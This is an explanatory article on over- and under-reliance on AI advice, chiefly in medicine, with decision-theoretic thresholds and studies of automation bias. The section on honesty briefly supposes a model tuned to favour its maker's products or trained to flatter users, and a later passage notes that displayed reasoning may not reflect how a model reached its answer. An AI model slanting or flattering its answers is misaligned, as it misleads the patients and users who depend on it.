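# When to trust AI judgment as much as a person's: the errors of trusting too much and too little

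## What are the two errors?

People now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems for opinions they used to get only from other people, such as what illness a patient has or whether a contract is sound. They have to decide how much weight to give such an opinion compared with the judgment of a competent person. They can err by crediting the system with competence it lacks or by denying it competence it has. Engineers and psychologists observed both errors in cockpits and factories long before people asked chatbots for advice. Philosophers have a related debate about when a layperson should simply take a human expert's word.

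A patient came to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that had travelled to the lungs. The patient improved and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication was not working. Researchers later gave the records to an OpenAI model, whose output pointed to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can cause inflammation. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), lupus was the right answer. Nobody acted on the output, because the hospital had treated the patient before the researchers ran the model. But a doctor who had seen the output at the time and dismissed it would have made a mistake.

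The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists a case where the mistake would instead have been to follow an alert. The sepsis alert, apparently AI-generated, reportedly prompted a move to give intravenous fluid to a patient on dialysis. Fluid is a standard early treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but failing kidneys cannot clear the excess, and a clinician stepped in.

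The lupus case comes from a larger experiment. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o1 model and two attending (senior) physicians each list possible diagnoses for 76 real emergency cases, working from the written record. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. At triage, when staff first sort arriving patients and know least about them, o1's list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 51 cases (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two attending physicians.

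So a doctor who always took o1's list would have beaten both physicians but still missed the diagnosis in 25 patients, about one in three. Someone who could tell which 25 those were would do better still, but average accuracy doesn't identify them. Refusing the AI's advice sacrifices more accuracy with newer systems. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) offers some hints about when to refuse. It tested models on real emergency visits for chest pain and examined the failures that remained even when a model had the whole record. In these failures, the models based the diagnosis on a single test value, whereas emergency physicians start from the patient's history and update on trends.

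### Belief and action

Separate terms help distinguish what people believe about a system from what they do with its advice. *Overattribution* is believing that a system is more competent, or more reliably competent, than it is. *Underattribution* is believing that it is less so. *Reliance* is what a person does with AI advice, whatever they believe or feel about the system. *Over-reliance* is following the advice more often than would give the best expected result, and *under-reliance* is following it less often than that.

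The words "more often" and "expected" matter here. A doctor who follows a very good adviser will sometimes follow it into a wrong diagnosis, and that alone doesn't make the doctor over-reliant, any more than losing one hand makes someone a bad card player. (Many researchers do count case by case, so that accepting any piece of wrong advice is over-reliance.)

People usually act on what they believe about an AI system, but not always. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, got an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong and thought the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukemia. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol whenever the system flagged a patient, and she needed a physician's approval to override it. If Beebe was right about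 her patient, following the protocol would have been a mistake in action but not in her belief. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a person may have to rely on a system they don't highly trust. They conclude that researchers should measure reliance directly and not infer it from the trust people report.

An operator may also trust an automatic controller but leave it off, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Someone who looked only at the operator's behaviour would wrongly conclude that the operator distrusts it.

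### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The two-sided view comes from research on automation. Parasuraman and Riley nam​ed the errors in 1997, and the field still uses their terms. *Misuse* is relying too much on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. They added a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering the effect on human performance. Beebe's situation is arguably closest to abuse, since she acted on the alert because of the hospital's rule, not her own opinion of the algorithm.

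Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rarely the condition they want to detect occurs. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90 of every 100 patients who have sepsis and 5 of every 100 who don't. If one patient in a hundred has sepsis, then among 10,000 patients the alarm goes off correctly for 90 and wrongly for 495. A nurse who answers every alarm finds sepsis about 15% of the time, and may well stop answering. But a patient with an alarm is about fifteen times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient, so ignoring the alarm could still be disuse even though most alarms are false.

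The same kind of aid can produce either error. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) compares two sets of experiments in which students looked at photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was there. In one set, students saw a computer aid's verdict before they answered. They erred on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, so misuse outweighed disuse. In the other set, students saw the verdict only after answering, and later chose whether a small reward would depend on their own decisions or the aid's. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own decisions.

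The comparison is indirect, as Dzindolet and colleagues admit. Judging slide by slide differs from placing one bet, and some of the 27% must be slides the students would have got wrong unaided. Still, the two results make it hard to conclude that people are simply too trusting of machines or simply too suspicious of them.

Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust should match a system's capability, in which case it is *calibrated*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the system feed this attitude, which shapes the person's intentions, and these lead to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust and tends to lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is distrust and tends to lead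 to disuse.

Lee and See add two refinements, *resolution* and *specificity*. Trust has poor resolution when someone feels much the same about a system that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. It lacks specificity when someone judges a system well overall but doesn't know which of its functions are weak, or doesn't adjust when conditions change, such as when a sensor feeding it breaks. Specificity seems the harder of the two to achieve for a general-purpose AI model, which people use for tasks as different as writing poems and looking up drug doses.

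### What it means to trust a system like a person

*Human-level trust* is the trust placed in a competent person in a given role, whose judgment others act on without redoing it each time. A surgeon who operates based on a radiologist's report does not normally interpret the scan independently first. Such trust involves *deference*, which means adopting another's judgment because of its source, without first being persuaded by the reasons for it.

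Such trust always has a scope. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, on which a source is an authority for a given person, in a given domain, at a given time and relative to a given goal. The question "Is the AI as good as a doctor?" has no answer until these are specified. For o1, they can be specified fairly narrowly. Brodeur and colleagues tested text-based reasoning, mostly in internal and emergency medicine, and caution that the results may not carry over to fields such as surgery. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told reporters that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release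 about emergency room "decisions", because the task was to write a second opinion, not manage a patient in real time.

Two attending physicians missed the diagnosis at triage about half the time, yet nobody proposes to take away their standing. This is partly because emergency staff mostly have to decide who needs what care now, and naming the disease can often wait. It is also because trust in professionals has never depended only on how often they are right.

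People trust professionals partly because of their *training*. Lee and See note that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. People also rely on a professional's *track record*, which is the reason for trust that transfers most easily to AI, since researchers can test a model on thousands of past cases. The other reasons are *honesty* and *accountability*. A careless doctor can lose a licence or a lawsuit, but Angelo (2026) reported in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* that, as of May 2026, there was no formal framework for accountability over AI diagnoses.

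A good general practitioner is safe partly because she can say "I don't know" and refer strange cases onward. Lange argues that AI systems lack such markers of possible failure, showing neither hesitation nor self-doubt. This is too strong for current language models, which do produce sentences expressing doubt. But those sentences are useful as a warning only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong.

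Honesty should be judged separately from ability, because a capable adviser can still mislead. A financial adviser on commission may understand pensions perfectly and still recommend the wrong one. Research on trust between people has long made this distinction. Lee and See cite work from 1953 that distinguished a speaker's expertise from their motive to lie, and a later scheme that divides the grounds of trust into ability, integrity and benevolence. For automation, they use the parallel terms *performance* (what the system does), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it).

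People disagree about whether an AI model can have a motive of its own, but the distinction holds either way. A company could tune a model to favour the company's products, or train it on users' approval until it flatters them. Either model could score very well on a medical exam and still give a patient a slanted answer, and the more competent it was, the harder the slant would be to spot.

### How a language model learns

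To build a language model, engineers start with an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and cut it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, takes in the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts these numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. After many repetitions, the network can continue a text much as a person might have. In further training, people, or other models standing in for them, rate answers, and the procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For tasks with checkable answers, such as a sum or a program that must pass a test, the model generates many attempts and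 the procedure reinforces whatever produced the correct ones.

The first stage of training raises the question of imitation because it rewards a network for matching what people wrote, whether or not it was true. If most writers repeat a mistaken belief about a drug, a network that repeats it gets a better score than one that corrects it. *Imitative competence* is ability acquired by learning to reproduce what people have said or done. *Independent judgment* is judgment that responds to whether a claim is true, beyond repeating what others have said about it. Training on checkable answers pushes a network towards independent judgment, because it rewards a correct answer that no one had written down, but few of the questions that patients bring to a doctor can be checked quickly. Knowing how a network was trained therefore doesn't settle whether its judgment deserves less trust because it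 originated in imitation.

The simplest form of this worry is that the model memorised the answers. Brodeur and colleagues tested for this in an earlier version of o1, using published teaching cases. The model's answers included the correct diagnosis for 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But most of the cases were in the earlier group, so the test could have missed a modest effect of memorisation.

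Scores like these measure performance, which is how well a system does on a task. Competence is its capacity to do the task under suitable conditions. Performance can understate or overstate competence. A model that receives only text may miss a diagnosis that was obvious from the patient's colour, even if its reasoning about the text was sound. But as Brodeur and colleagues point out, clinicians had selected and tidied many of the standard test cases, and a model that does well on those may do worse with a busy ward's unedited records.

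## How should the two errors be weighed against each other?

Whether a person relies on an AI system affects the decision only when the two disagree. If a surgeon and an AI give different answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs surgery, exactly one of them is right, and the surgeon has to choose which answer to act on.

Let *q* be the chance that the AI is right, given that the two disagree. Let *A* be the loss from following the AI when it is wrong, and *B* the loss from rejecting it when it is right. Someone who follows the AI loses *A* with probability 1 − *q*, so their expected loss is (1 − *q*)*A*. Someone who rejects it has an expected loss of *qB*. Following is better when (1 − *q*)*A* is smaller than *qB*, which rearranges to:

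*q* > *A*/(*A* + *B*)

If following a wrong AI is as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold for following the AI is 50%, and the person should go with whichever answer is more likely to be right. If following a wrong AI is nine times as bad, the person should follow it only if it is right in more than 90% of disagreements.

Doctors already make treatment decisions with a rule of this form. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out in terms of expected utility, gives the probability of disease at which treating a patient is as good as not treating. That probability varies widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. Clinicians may treat malaria even when they think it unlikely, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

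People often can't say how much worse one error is than the other, but the rule can be used in reverse to work this out from the risk at which they would act. Suppose a man would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. As *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

### A worked example

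An AI's overall accuracy differs from *q*. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to fail whether the person is right or wrong. In 100 typical cases, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in 2. Only the AI is right in 18 (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), and only the person is right in 8 (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The AI is therefore right in about 69% of the 26 cases where they disagree.

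It can be rational to overrule an adviser who is more accurate than you are. The AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for following the AI is 50%, so the person should follow it. If wrongly following the AI (*A*) is three times as bad as wrongly overruling it (*B*), the threshold is 75%, so the person should not follow it. Always following the AI in the disagreements would then do 8 × 3 = 24 units of harm, and never following it would do 18.

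A shortcut for this calculation is to divide the AI's odds of being right by the person's. Those odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the ratio is 2.25, which is also the odds that the AI is right when they disagree (18 to 8). The person should therefore follow the AI as long as *A* is less than 2.25 times *B*. If the AI were 99% accurate, its odds would be 99 to 1 and the ratio would be almost 25. The shortcut fails if the AI and the person tend to make the same mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that overlapping information makes AI advice less valuable even to a perfectly rational decision-maker.

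*A* and *B* also depend on which answer the AI gives. The man described earlier thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If the AI's answer is "cancer" and the doctor's is "no cancer", following a wrong AI means an unnecessary biopsy, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the answers are reversed, following a wrong AI means missing a cancer, and the threshold is 80%. The AI's chance of being right, *q*, is 69% in both cases, so he should follow the AI in the first and the doctor in the second. He should therefore have the biopsy whenever either answer is "cancer".

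### Paying for a check

The person may also be able to find out who is right before acting. Suppose a check always gives the correct answer but carries a loss of *k*. It is worth making when *k* is below both (1 − *q*)*A* and *qB*, the expected losses from following and rejecting the AI. With *q* at 69% and both *A* and *B* equal to 1, a check is worth making if *k* is below 0.31. If *A* rises to 3, that limit rises to 0.69. A check is worth most when *q* is at the threshold, where following and rejecting have equal expected losses.

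If a check is available, there are two thresholds instead of one. If *A* is 3, *B* is 1 and the check costs 0.3, the person should reject the AI when *q* is below 30%, follow it when *q* is above 90%, and check in between. Pauker and Kassirer added a similar pair of thresholds for medical tests, including imperfect ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how a doctor rules the disease out below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a similar division in an online fact-checking experiment, where the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave uncertain ones to people.

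Often a person can check an AI's answer only by doing the work themselves, which takes time and may still produce a wrong answer. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues) analyses a person who either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the problem subtracts λ for effort. A person who gets a fraction *a* of problems right should accept the AI's answer when its chance of being right is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β).

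For someone who never makes mistakes, with β at 1 and λ at 0.5, that is 75%. If the person is right only 80% of the time, it drops to 55%, because doing the work themselves is less worthwhile. If the person never makes mistakes but the penalty for a wrong decision is 9, it rises to 95%.

This rule only helps if the AI's stated confidence is accurate, because the person uses it to decide which answers to accept. The same researchers tried training models to maximise the expected payoff of the person and AI together, even if that made the models less accurate. On data about hospital deaths, a simple model's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the payoff it earned on test cases fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The expected payoff includes extra credit for confidence in the right answer, and the earned payoff doesn't.

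### Scoring people's reliance

Experimenters rarely know *q* for each case, so they usually score reliance by whether each piece of advice was correct. A person can accept correct advice, accept wrong advice (over-reliance), reject correct advice (under-reliance) or reject wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often measure the two errors separately.

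Experimenters also report how accurate the final decisions were, but accuracy alone can mislead. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that it can rise just because people accept more advice. In the example above, a person who followed the AI in a random half of the disagreements would be right in about 85 of 100 cases, and one who followed it every time would be right in 90, though neither would have shown any ability to tell good advice from bad.

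Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that judging reliance by how each case turned out leads to contradictions. Suppose the person in the example follows the AI in 15 of the 18 disagreements where it is right and 6 of the 8 where it is wrong. They are then right in 89 of 100 cases. In 8 of their 11 errors they accepted wrong advice (including the two cases where both were wrong from the start), so on the usual measure their main problem is over-reliance. Yet they would have been right in 90 cases if they had always followed the AI, which suggests that they relied on it too little.

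Guo and colleagues also criticize the usual measure for treating all errors alike. Following a wrong AI is a minor misjudgment if the person's own answer was no more likely to be right than the AI's, and a serious one if it was much more likely.

They propose comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, then picks one. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which someone follows the AI. The *rational baseline* is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following the person, which is 90 here. The *rational benchmark* is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who uses the information visible in each case to choose the answer more likely to be right.

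To calculate the benchmark, suppose the 26 disagreements are about medical scans, 16 clear and 10 blurred. The AI is right on 14 of the clear scans and 4 of the blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker follows it on the clear scans and rejects it on the blurred ones, getting 14 + 6 = 20 of the disagreements right and 92 of the 100 cases right overall. They follow the AI in 16 of the 26 disagreements, or 62%, which Guo and colleagues define as the appropriate level of reliance. The person followed it in 21 of the 26, or 81%, so they over-relied on the AI.

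Following the AI too often caused the smaller part of this person's shortfall. If the ideal decision-maker had to follow the AI 21 times, they would choose all 16 clear scans and 5 of the blurred ones, and would be right in 91 cases on average. The drop from 92 to 91 is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often. The remaining drop from 91 to the person's actual 89 is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, two cases here, to put different experiments on one scale. Telling this person to trust the AI less would recover at most one case in 100, while teaching them to notice blurred scans could recover more.

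Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Online workers answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that got 65% of them right. In a pilot, people working alone got 67%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did 20.1% better, in relative terms, than unassisted workers, and also did better than the AI. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer did not significantly improve their results further. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that workers were relying on the AI too much.

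Guo and colleagues agreed that workers followed the AI too often, but found that this accounted for only a small part of the gap between the workers' scores and the benchmark. Most of the gap came from discrimination loss, meaning that workers accepted the AI's answer on the wrong questions. An explanation should therefore help people see where the AI is likely to fail, because adjusting their overall level of trust would close much less of the gap.

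The benchmark is demanding, though. The ideal decision-maker knows exactly how likely each answer is to be right, which no worker could. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every question is different. Guo and colleagues' main figure is an upper bound, which they calculated as if the ideal decision-maker already knew the experiment's results. A more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, led to the same conclusions. But a large discrimination loss doesn't show that the workers could have done much better with what they knew.

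Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Bansal and colleagues report that people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. An ideal decision-maker who had both the people's answers and the AI's would have done only slightly better than one who had just the AI's. There was therefore little to gain from judging when to trust the AI, and the participants would have done better to follow it nearly every time. In many other trials, human-AI teams have also done worse than the AI alone.

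### Different names for the same behaviour

Researchers have not settled on one way to count the errors. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten studies used the traditional measure, which compares the final decision with the advice. Another ten used an "appropriateness" measure, in which people give a first answer before seeing the advice, and researchers count only the cases where one of that answer and the AI's was right and the other wrong. The remaining two used a "dominance" measure, which is based on whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. The table shows how each approach labels the same behaviour.

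| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
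| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

When someone corrects a mistake by taking good advice, one measure classes this as appropriate reliance and another as a kind of over-reliance. The traditional measure classes someone who was already wrong before seeing the AI's wrong answer as over-reliant, although the advice may have changed nothing. Comparing rates of over-reliance from different studies is therefore risky.

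The studies also measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance (thirteen studies versus eight), and Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have somewhat overlooked under-reliance. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and novices may be worse than professionals at noticing when an AI's answer looks odd.

### Base rates

*q* can differ sharply between one kind of disagreement and another. Suppose the AI is still right 90% of the time and the person 80%, with independent errors, and each is equally accurate on the sick and the healthy. They screen 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. They still disagree in 26% of cases, and the AI is still right in 69% of those. But when the AI says "sick" and the person says "healthy", the AI is right in 18 cases and wrong in 792, so *q* is about 2%. When the answers are reversed, the AI is right in 1,782 cases and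 wrong in 8, so *q* is over 99%. The 69% average is therefore far too high for the first kind of disagreement and much too low for the second. Following the AI when only it finds disease is justified only if missing a case is at least 44 times as bad as a false alarm.

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI leans towards a rare disease. They gave 46 people in the UK lists of symptoms and asked whether each fictitious patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They told participants that colds were the most common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Each participant worked through 60 cases with each of two AIs, one trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The researchers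 chose the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

Participants treated the two AIs very differently, although both were equally accurate. When a participant was wrong and the AI was right, the participant switched to the AI's answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced AI, but 12% with the unbalanced one. Participants were also better at resisting the unbalanced AI's mistakes, keeping a correct first answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced AI. Von Felten and colleagues think people noticed that the unbalanced AI was skewed and stopped listening to it, even when it was right. But the skew still influenced their answers. Participants chose dengue more often after seeing the unbalanced AI's advice, and as the session went on, they chose it more often even before seeing the advice.

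The low figure of 12% may make the participants look more unreasonable than they were. They had read that dengue was very rare, but the researchers drew the cases from artificial data in which it was as common as a cold. If a participant believed the instructions and rejected yet another dengue diagnosis, the study would have counted this as under-reliance whenever the diagnosis was correct. In a European clinic, the same rejection would nearly always be right. A test of reliance can therefore show whether people's trust is well judged only if its mix of cases resembles the one they will meet or have been told to expect.

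### Who bears each loss

The threshold rule takes *A* and *B* as given, but the person deciding may face different losses from the people affected. Suppose the two errors are equally bad for patients. A doctor who follows a wrong AI might have to explain to a court why they trusted a machine over their own judgment, while rejecting a right AI seems like an ordinary mistake. If this makes following a wrong AI three times as bad for the doctor, the doctor's threshold is 75%, while the patients' is 50%. With *q* at 69%, the doctor rejects the AI and gets 18 of the 26 disagreements wrong, instead of the 8 they would have gotten wrong by following it.

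Institutions can also push people to trust AI too much. Beebe, the nurse who thought a sepsis alert was wrong, needed a physician's approval to override it. A rule like that makes alerts harder to reject whether or not they are right, so staff will follow some that they ought to reject. Busy clinicians will probably also check less often than patients would like, because checking takes their time and mostly benefits the patient.

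Losses from rejecting good advice are also harder to see. If a doctor gives a harmful drug because an AI recommended it, the patient's record contains the recommendation, the drug and the reaction. If the doctor ignores a correct suggestion and the patient gets sicker, people may not realize the AI was right, because patients sometimes get sicker anyway. The AI Incident Database could list the sepsis alert because somebody noticed a bad recommendation and reported it, while the lupus diagnosis in Boston came to light because researchers ran a model on old records.

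Harm from failing to act is harder to trace than harm from acting. This doesn't always favour rejecting the AI, because following its advice can also mean failing to act. If a doctor wrongly accepts an AI's output of "no cancer", the error is over-reliance, and the harm is as hard to trace as if the doctor had wrongly rejected a correct finding of cancer. A bank that turns down a loan applicant who would have repaid never finds out, whether it followed an AI's advice or overruled it.

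These gaps in the record also distort people's estimates of *q*. People will underestimate an AI's reliability if they hear about its visible failures but not about its good advice that was ignored, and they will overestimate it if they never learn of its silent failures. To estimate *q* properly, an institution has to record the person's first answer and the AI's answer in every case, including those where nobody took the AI's advice, and then find out which was right.

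## What happens when people give AI judgment too much weight?

Over-reliance is easiest to study when researchers know which advice is wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one such trial, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

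About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians, who did not know which advice each participant had received, graded the participants' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The graders also scored each participant's top diagnosis, giving half marks for a reasonable alternative, according to MedPath's copy of the trial registration. On that score the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

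These averages understate how much a planted error lowered scores, because three of the six cases had none. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap between their unadjusted scores for the top diagnosis must have been about 29 points on the other three.

But the trial doesn't show how much worse physicians did with the faulty advice than they would have done without AI. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the gap between them combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice. Physicians working alone might also have scored 73%. The trial also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it shows that training didn't prevent the effect in these physicians, but not whether training reduced it. The physicians also couldn't know that someone had corrupted half of the advice. Given how good ChatGPT's unaltered advice seems to have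 been, following it may have been a reasonable policy, even though it led to errors in this trial.

### Experience helps, but not enough

An earlier experiment found a larger effect among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from an AI, but the AI was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

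| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Correct on all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the two rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, better than the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups. These two groups rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and still went wrong on most of the images with wrong suggestions. So besides trusting the AI too much, they were bad at telling when to trust it, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

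The experiment shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. It had no unaided readings for comparison, nothing was at stake for patients, and Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

Sánchez also describes a small eye-tracking study that did include unaided readings. Ten British breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is the second kind of automation bias, where people overlook what the system did not flag. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors, so the drop may not be the same size in ordinary screening.

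People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way. At least part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty with bad advice.

Evidence from real practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier trained to identify which notes came from doctors who had the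 chatbot's help did little better than guessing. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors may still have occasionally deferred to a wrong answer, since that would barely change the notes as a whole.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who follows wrong advice might discover the mistake by seeing what happens to the patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) with people who worked as doctors, recruited through an online survey platform. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a drug whose effectiveness was unproven, and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the classification was meaningless because both groups responded identically.

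In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the "low-sensitivity" ones. On average, they left about 13 of the 30 "low-sensitivity" patients untreated, which would have meant six to seven fewer recoveries. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

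In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. The label can't explain all of this mistake, since people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, but it plausibly explains the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

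Following the AI also made its error harder to discover. In the second experiment, the average doctor left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The doctor had to compare the treated patients with those few to see that the drug was useless for that group. A doctor who had ignored the labels and treated half of each group would have had a much better test.

The doctors in the first experiment also said how reliable they thought the AI was and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer predicted how they treated patients, which is one more reason to measure reliance directly.

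Vinas and colleagues concede that following the classification may have been sensible. Doctors learn to work within validated systems, and these participants knew nothing else about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was experimental. This justifies their treatment decisions better than their ratings of the drug, which should have reflected the recoveries they had just seen. The study also didn't include a group given the same labels by a human source. The team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public using a classification that wasn't described as AI-based, so the effect may come from being given any label.

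### Why people follow wrong advice

Fluent wording may be one reason people give AI judgment too much weight. A language model's wrong diagnosis can sound as assured as a right one, and people may take that assurance as a sign of reliability. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed a suggested category and the doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* followed a two-way label, neither of which involved persuasive prose.

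Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. These steps give the model more room to compute and can improve its answers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing them to users encourages unjustified deference. Text that states an assumption and then revises it reads like a person thinking, which makes the system seem like something one could ask for a judgment.

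According to Lack and colleagues, users defer to an AI system when they believe not only that it can think but also that it knows more or reasons better than they do. Believing that it can think isn't enough, since people don't let just anyone who can think calculate a drug dose. Users who defer may then assume that a model that is good at one task, such as finding pneumonia on chest scans, is good at similar tasks nobody has tested. The reasoning steps a model displays may not reflect how it actually reached its answer, and many products show only a summary of them.

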